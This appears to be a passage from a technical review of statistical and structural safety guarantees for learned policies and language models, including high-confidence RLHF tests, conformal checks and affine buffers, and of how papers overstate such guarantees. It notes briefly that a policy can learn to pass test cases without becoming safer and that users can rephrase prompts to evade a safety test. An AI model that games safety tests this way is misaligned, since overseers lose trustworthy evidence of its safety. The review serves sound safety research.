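Repeated testing weakens the result. Suppose a developer retrains until a policy passes, and every candidate has a violation rate just above 1%. Each candidate has about a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one of 20 passes is about 64%. Dividing the 5% by the 20 planned attempts corrects for this, but each test then needs about 600 clean trials instead of 300. If the developer trains on the failed trials, the next test also needs new trials, because a policy can learn to pass those cases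 without becoming safer in general.

The *Seldonian framework*, which Philip Thomas and others introduced in 2017, makes a test of this kind part of the learning algorithm. The user supplies a measure of harm g and a tolerance δ, and the algorithm must satisfy

Pr(g(returned model) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

The algorithm trains a candidate on one part of the data and uses the rest to compute an upper confidence bound on g. If the bound is at most zero, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it reports "No Solution Found", which counts as safe. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) describes earlier algorithms for digital marketing as a special case whose only requirement was to improve performance with high probability.

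The guarantee limits how often the whole procedure returns an unsafe model, not the chance that a returned model is unsafe. Suppose 99% of candidates are unsafe and each of these has a 10% chance of passing. The procedure then returns an unsafe model 9.9% of the time, which is within a tolerance of 10%. But it returns a safe model at most 1% of the time, so at least 90% of the models it returns are unsafe.

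### High-confidence RLHF

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, apply the Seldonian framework to language models. As in constrained alignment, one learned model scores helpfulness and another, the cost model, scores harm. The safety test scores the trained model's responses to m held-out prompts and computes the upper bound

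average cost + t × (standard deviation)/√m,

where t is about 1.28 for δ = 0.1. With 4,000 prompts and a standard deviation of 5, the second term is 0.10, so a model with an average cost of −0.2 would pass a limit of zero. The formula assumes that the average is normally distributed, which may be a poor approximation if a few rare responses have extreme costs. Hoeffding's inequality avoids this assumption for bounded scores but gives a looser bound. If costs range from −20 to 20, the second term becomes 0.68.

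During training, the method adds a larger allowance of the same kind to the cost, so the candidate is likely to pass by a margin. This larger allowance also compensates for comparing many models on the same data.

In 30 repetitions with δ = 0.1, the method never returned an unsafe model. By the calculation used for the 300 trials, 30 runs without a failure put the failure rate below 9.5% with 95% confidence, which is just enough to support the claimed 10%. But the repetitions resampled the same data, so they were not fully independent. In addition, every candidate passed the test, so the experiment does not show whether the test would stop an unsafe model.

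The test uses the cost model's average score, so any error in that model affects the result. Chittepu and colleagues train the cost model only on comparisons, leaving out terms that an earlier method used to raise the costs of harmful responses and lower those of harmless ones. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so the zero point is uncertain. If all the scores were 5 points lower, the cost model would fit the comparisons equally well, but more language models would pass the test.

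A test that used human judgment directly would avoid this problem. If people judged 300 fresh responses to randomly chosen prompts and found none harmful, the test would show with 95% confidence that those judges would consider fewer than about 1% of such responses harmful.

### Conformal and scenario checks

Random trials can also correct a learned safe set. Albert Lin and Somil Bansal have developed ways to do this for value functions trained with DeepReach. In a simple version, an engineer draws random states, simulates the learned policy from each one, and finds the highest learned value among the states that led to a crash. Only states above that value are still labeled safe.

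With 300 random states, a *scenario* bound gives the engineer 95% confidence that at most about 1% of states keep a safe label and still lead to a crash. A *conformal* bound uses the same ranking but averages over the possible samples, so the chance that the next random state keeps a false safe label is at most 1 in 301.

These percentages are shares of all states. If only a tenth of the states keep their safe label, the scenario bound allows up to 10% of those to be unsafe. The check would also usually miss the narrow cone of false labels in the braking example. A solver could find it, but solvers usually become impractical with dozens of state variables, while simulation remains practical.

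*Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) uses conformal ranking to decide who should receive a treatment. The method keeps the probability of treating someone who would have done better without treatment at or below a chosen level α. Nobody can observe this harm directly, because each person's outcome is seen either with treatment or without it, never both. But a randomized experiment gives partial evidence. When outcomes are recorded only as good or bad, a good outcome after treatment rules out harm, though a bad one does not prove it. The method compares each new person with earlier participants and assigns treatment only if the evidence against harm is strong enough.

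The limit holds for any sample size, even if the model that predicts outcomes is wrong, although a poor model can reduce the benefit. At α = 5%, the treatment harms at most 50 out of 1,000 new people on average. The 1,000 include people whom the method leaves untreated, so treating a random 5% would meet the limit even if the treatment harmed everyone who got it.

### Safety by network structure

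Some limits are easy to build into a network that controls a robot. If the last layer caps the motor command at 1, the command cannot exceed 1, whatever the weights are. A limit on the robot's position is harder to build in, because the position depends on how the robot moves after each command.

In *POLICEd RL*, Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr (2024) handle limits of the form Cs ≤ d, such as a straight wall. They place a buffer region in front of the wall and force the policy to be *affine* there, so its action is a linear function of the state plus a constant. They do this with POLICE, an earlier algorithm that makes the whole buffer lie within one of the regions where a ReLU network is affine.

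Suppose the robot's motion is also within ε of an affine function throughout the buffer. The engineer then only has to check that the robot moves away from the wall at a speed of at least 2ε at every corner of the buffer. At the corners, the affine approximation then moves away from the wall at a speed of at least ε. As with the linear bounds for barrier networks, a bound that holds at the corners holds everywhere in the buffer. The true motion differs from the approximation by at most ε, so it never points toward the wall.

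In one example, a point moves at most 0.1 per step below a wall at height 0.7. The buffer extends from 0.6 to 0.7, so the point cannot jump over it in one step. The motion is exactly linear, so ε is zero, and checking the buffer's four corners is enough. With 20 state variables, a box-shaped buffer has about a million corners, although other shapes have fewer.

If the corners pass and ε is valid, the guarantee holds with certainty for every starting state on the safe side of the wall. It applies only once training has produced a policy that passes. It also requires an environment without randomness and an action that directly controls the speed toward the wall, so it doesn't cover the braking robot, whose action controls its acceleration.

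Bouvier and colleagues suggest estimating ε from data, and note that the guarantee holds as long as the estimate exceeds the true value, though a large overestimate makes learning harder. A robot with a top speed of 0.15 m/s cannot meet the corner condition with ε = 0.1, because it would have to retreat at 0.2 m/s. In simulations with a seven-jointed arm, their method met the constraint more reliably and earned more reward than the methods they compared it with.

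| Method | Guarantee | Probability | Inputs covered | Cost in performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin of at least Lε | The limit holds at every step | Certain if L and ε are valid | All inputs for which L and ε are valid | Fewer allowed actions |
| 300 clean trials | Violation rate below about 1% | 95% confidence | Inputs distributed as in the trials | None, apart from the trials |
| Scenario check with 300 states | At most about 1% of states have a false safe label | 95% confidence | States distributed as in the sample | A smaller safe set |
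| High-confidence RLHF | Average cost score within the limit, or no model | At least 1 − δ over repeated training | Prompts distributed as in the test | Stricter training, and sometimes no model |
| Conformal policy learning | The treatment harms at most a share α of people | On average over experiments | People from the same population | Fewer people treated |
| Affine buffer | The state never crosses the boundary | Certain if ε is valid and the corners pass | All safe starting states | A less flexible policy near the boundary |

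### When the inputs change

The usual objection to these guarantees is that they lapse when the inputs change after testing, which is correct for the statistical methods. Chittepu and colleagues say their guarantee assumes a fixed distribution of prompts, and users may rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection. If no prompt is more than ten times as common in use as in the test, a 1% violation rate in testing can rise to at most 10% in use. But an attacker who finds one prompt that reliably causes a violation can use it every time, and the test does not limit how often violations then occur.

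Margins and affine buffers do not depend on how often an input occurs. If people block the warehouse robot's usual route and it spends all day near a wall, a valid ε still protects it. But a wet floor could make ε invalid, and the guarantee would then fail even if the route stayed the same.

Guarantees about idealized policies also stop applying when someone moves the warehouse shelves, so the objection is a reason to keep checking the assumptions, but not to prefer those guarantees.

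Developers can repeat the statistical tests on recent inputs, using a stricter threshold to allow for the number of tests. This works best when conditions change slowly and single failures are tolerable, because the new test may come after the first accident. Developers who know how the mix of inputs has changed can also give more weight to test cases that have become more common. Jin and Egami say their method extends to such shifts, but as with reward models, reweighting cannot make up for missing data.

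## How papers bound, report or leave out the difference

Engineers choosing among these methods usually start with the abstracts, where a word such as "provable" or "certified" may describe the trained network or only something that the network approximates. The table compares eight papers on this point, three of which have "provably" or "certified" in the title. The eight papers are not a random sample, so the table cannot show how common any practice is.

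| Paper | Claim in the title or abstract | What the theorem is about | What the experiments ran | Where the authors state the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paternain and colleagues, 2019 | Constrained reinforcement learning has zero duality gap | Every possible policy, with a second theorem for nearly universal classes | Full and coarse tables in a gridworld | In the second theorem and a remark on common policies |
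| Rafailov and colleagues, 2023 | A simple training loss solves the standard RLHF problem | Every distribution over responses | Language models with up to 6 billion parameters | In an assumption in an appendix |
| Wu and colleagues, 2024 | Verified safety over much longer horizons, and no violations in whole episodes | Trained controllers coupled to a network model of the motion, for K steps | Trained controllers in simulated driving and drone tasks | In the problem definition, but not the conclusion |
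| Solanki and colleagues (CARe), 2025 | Certified reachability | The trained network | The same network | In the certified error bound |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2025 | An optimal constrained model, up to a parametrization gap | The best model that a network class can represent | Two 7-billion-parameter models after a few passes of training | In the abstract and the theorems |
| Oh and colleagues, 2025 | A permissive enough filter costs no long-run performance | A perfect filter | Two filters built from learned networks | In the experiments section |
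| Du and colleagues (primal-dual DPO), 2025 | Rigorous bounds on lost reward and violations | A policy with an entry for every prompt and response | A 7-billion-parameter model | In the implementation notes and future work |
| *SB-TRPO*, 2026 revision | The exact update reaches zero cost in finite problems, and the approximation improves locally | An exact update, then small steps along exact gradients | Networks with two hidden layers of 64 units | In the abstract and the limitations |

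### Five reporting practices

Some papers bound the difference by a named quantity. Zhang and colleagues describe their result in the abstract as optimal "up to an LLM parametrization gap", so someone who reads only the abstract still learns that the guarantee has an error term. Their theorems show how the loss depends on that gap, ν.

Other authors measure the difference or its effects. In CARe, a solver bounded the trained network's error throughout the region it checked. Oh and colleagues instead measured a consequence of the error, reporting that their value-based filter had "a non-zero violation count due to neural approximation error". They counted the learned filter's violations in two tasks. The count does not measure how far the filter's value function was from the exact one, so it cannot be used to predict the number of violations in a third task.

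A third practice is to assume the difference is small. Zhang and colleagues bound the loss in terms of ν and then write that "a small parametrization gap is reasonable". They report helpfulness and safety scores in their main experiments, and they do not list the fact that ν is unknown as a limitation.

Du and colleagues leave the difference to future work, where they hope to "extend our theoretical results to the policy parameterization setting". They expect this to be hard because the problem may no longer be convex. Their experiments depart from the theorem in other ways. The algorithm in the theorem searches a restricted set of policies, relies on human judgments of whether responses are safe, updates the penalty weight on violations after each round, and returns a policy drawn at random from all the rounds. The main version they tested drops the restriction and keeps the penalty weight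 fixed at 1, 2, 3 or 4. A second version updates the weight but uses a learned cost model in place of human judgments.

A paper may leave out the difference when summing up its claim. In their conclusion, Wu and colleagues give one key limitation, the "clearly weaker safety guarantees" that come from proving safety for a limited number of steps. They do not mention there that a real drone may move differently from the model. A careful reader can still infer this from the title, which refers to neural network models, and from the problem definition, which says that such models may be approximate.

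Their abstract also puts two kinds of evidence in one sentence. In the hardest task, a drone flying in three dimensions, the proof covers the first 15 steps, while the best competing method could be verified for only 4. The "perfect safety record" covers whole simulated episodes, and the evidence for it after step 15 comes only from testing.

### Why a bound in an unmeasured quantity tells a user little

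In the earlier example of constrained alignment, with scores between −1 and 1, β = 0.1 and a price of 1, the bound on the constraint error for one-shot training is √(42ν). If ν is below about 0.00024, the average safety score is within 0.1 of its ideal value. If ν is above about 0.095, the bound exceeds 2, the full range of the scores, so it rules nothing out. A developer who does not know ν cannot tell whether the bound is informative.

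Testing would not settle the matter, because ν covers every possible policy and every prompt. A network that learned to imitate a thousand policies might still fail on the next one. If it failed on one of the thousand, the cause could be poor training rather than limited capacity.

The developer can measure the safety gain itself, as Zhang and colleagues did. That measurement does not depend on ν and answers the user's question more directly than the bound does. They also gave both kinds of model 100 harmful prompts from the public AdvBench collection and had GPT-4o mini score the answers for safety. At every required safety gain, the iteratively trained model got the higher score more often than the other model did. These results are evidence about the particular models and prompts tested, and no theorem supports them.

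Sometimes the quantity in a bound can be computed, and the bound is vacuous. Du and colleagues' bound on violations depends on how well the human comparisons cover the responses that the ideal and trained models give. The theorem treats each pair of prompt and response separately, so data about similar responses do not tighten the bound. A response that never appears in the comparisons contributes more than the largest possible cost, whatever the value of the formula's free parameter. Language models rarely repeat a long response from the training data word for word, so in practice the bound would nearly always exceed the largest possible violation, even before multiplying by the theorem's unspecified constant.

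Du and colleagues correctly say that the bound approaches zero with enough data and coverage, but this requires comparisons that include almost every response the model might write.

### The case for idealized theorems

A theorem can be useful even if its bound is vacuous. Proofs about idealized objects are usually meant to show that a method aims at the right target. *SB-TRPO* describes its zero-cost formulation as a "clear, principled target for algorithm design". It argues that a positive cost limit confuses the problem with a tuning parameter, since nobody has an acceptable number of catastrophic failures in mind. Its theorem then shows that the exact update reaches the target in finite problems. Without such a result, a team could spend years improving the approximation of an update that leads to the wrong policy, as CPO's exact update does when the limit is zero.

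Idealized theorems can also correct false beliefs about what is possible. Oh and colleagues needed only a perfect filter to disprove the belief that safety filters must limit a policy's performance, because the belief was about filters in general. Engineers can also use the paper's definition to diagnose problems with a real filter. Violations mean that the filter lets unsafe actions through, while low reward may mean that it blocks safe ones.

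The third argument is that theory guides design. In the network version of *SB-TRPO*, β sets the required fraction of the possible cost reduction. Raising it from 0.6 to 0.9 moved the trained policies along a nearly straight line from more reward to more safety. On Car Circle, most updates were at an angle of 60° to 70° to the reward gradient, so they tended to increase reward while reducing cost. β therefore worked roughly as intended, although the networks met neither theorem's assumptions.

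### The case against them

Critics worry that readers will assume a theorem about a method also holds for its product, and Steier warns of "misleading confidence" for this reason. Wu and colleagues object that several well-known approaches based on barrier and Lyapunov functions offer "no practical formal safety guarantee" for neural network controllers. CPO's violations on Safety Gym show what can go wrong.

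Jia and Rinard, and later Szász and colleagues, similarly criticized certified robustness by showing that rounding can defeat verifiers. The proofs can be correct for real numbers, but a user who reads "certified" will probably take it to describe the program that runs on the computer.

The papers in the table give this worry some support. Du and colleagues compare their models with a competing method, P-SACPO, which scored about as well on one test set, and add that "unlike our algorithms" it has no theoretical guarantee. But their fixed-price models correspond at best to a single round of the theorem's algorithm. For one round, the formula allows a violation of at least 1.66 times the largest possible cost, again before the unspecified constant, so the tested models had no useful guarantee either. A third method, Beaver-v3, also has no guarantee and did better than the fixed-price models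 on that test set, though it needs more memory to train.

In their abstract, Oh and colleagues mention "zero violations during training" but not the violations under the value-based filter, which they report later. The abstract also recommends the most permissive filter available, although their theorem requires the filter to be safe too. A filter can be more permissive because it lets unsafe actions through.

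These examples are a reason to word claims more carefully, rather than to prove fewer idealized theorems. *SB-TRPO* words its claims carefully even in the abstract, where it attributes convergence in finite problems to the "idealised update" and claims only local improvement for the implemented version.

### What conferences ask authors to state

NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest machine learning conferences, requires authors to complete a checklist and rejects papers without one before review. Authors must answer whether the paper gives the full set of assumptions and a complete, correct proof for each theoretical result, and whether the abstract and introduction accurately reflect the paper's scope, including important assumptions.

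The NeurIPS guidelines come closest to addressing the difference between theorem and system in their guidance on limitations, under which authors "should reflect on how these assumptions might be violated in practice" and on what would follow. None of the 16 questions asks whether the experiments satisfy the theorems' assumptions. Authors who report error bars must state the assumptions behind them, such as normally distributed errors, but the guidelines contain no matching requirement for safety theorems.

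An author can therefore assume a separate entry for every prompt and response, run a language model that has no such entries, and truthfully answer "yes" to the question about assumptions. A good discussion of limitations would explain the mismatch, but the guidance only encourages such a discussion, and a "no" is generally not grounds for rejection. ACL Rolling Review, which reviews papers for conferences on language processing, similarly asks authors to point out strong assumptions and say how robust their results are when those assumptions fail.

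Reviewers of theory papers have little reason to ask about the difference. NeurIPS tells them to weigh assumptions against the novelty of the result and the "standard norms of the existing literature", and says that experiments are unnecessary. This is reasonable for a paper that offers only a theorem, but judging assumptions by existing norms makes an assumption easier to defend as more papers make it. *SB-TRPO*, for example, introduces its assumption of exact gradients with "As is common".

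Papers with both a theorem and an experiment would benefit from another checklist question about whether the experiments satisfy the theorem's assumptions and, if not, how large the difference is. Authors who cannot measure the difference could say so in a sentence.

### What a reader needs to judge a claim

Until conferences ask this question, readers have to look for the answer themselves. They need at least five pieces of information:

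- The object of the theorem, which may be the trained network, the best network in a class, or a policy that no network can represent.
- The norm, meaning how the authors measure error and over which inputs.
- The constants that multiply the error, such as 1/(1−γ) or 1/β, with the values from the experiments.
- The measured error of the system that ran, in the same norm as the theorem.
- The resulting number, next to the largest value the quantity could take, so that a vacuous bound is easy to recognize.

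CARe gives enough information to fill in the whole list. The object is a trained network with 16 hidden neurons, and the norm is the largest error over all states and times in the checked region. The main constant is the remaining time, which multiplies the residual. A solver bounded the residual, which gives an error of at most 0.243 in a task whose starting set has a radius of 0.71.

For constrained alignment, Zhang and colleagues specify the object, the norm and a formula for the constants, but they don't give the value of ν, so readers can't calculate the constants. For a developer deciding whether to use their method, the plot comparing required and measured safety gains is more useful.
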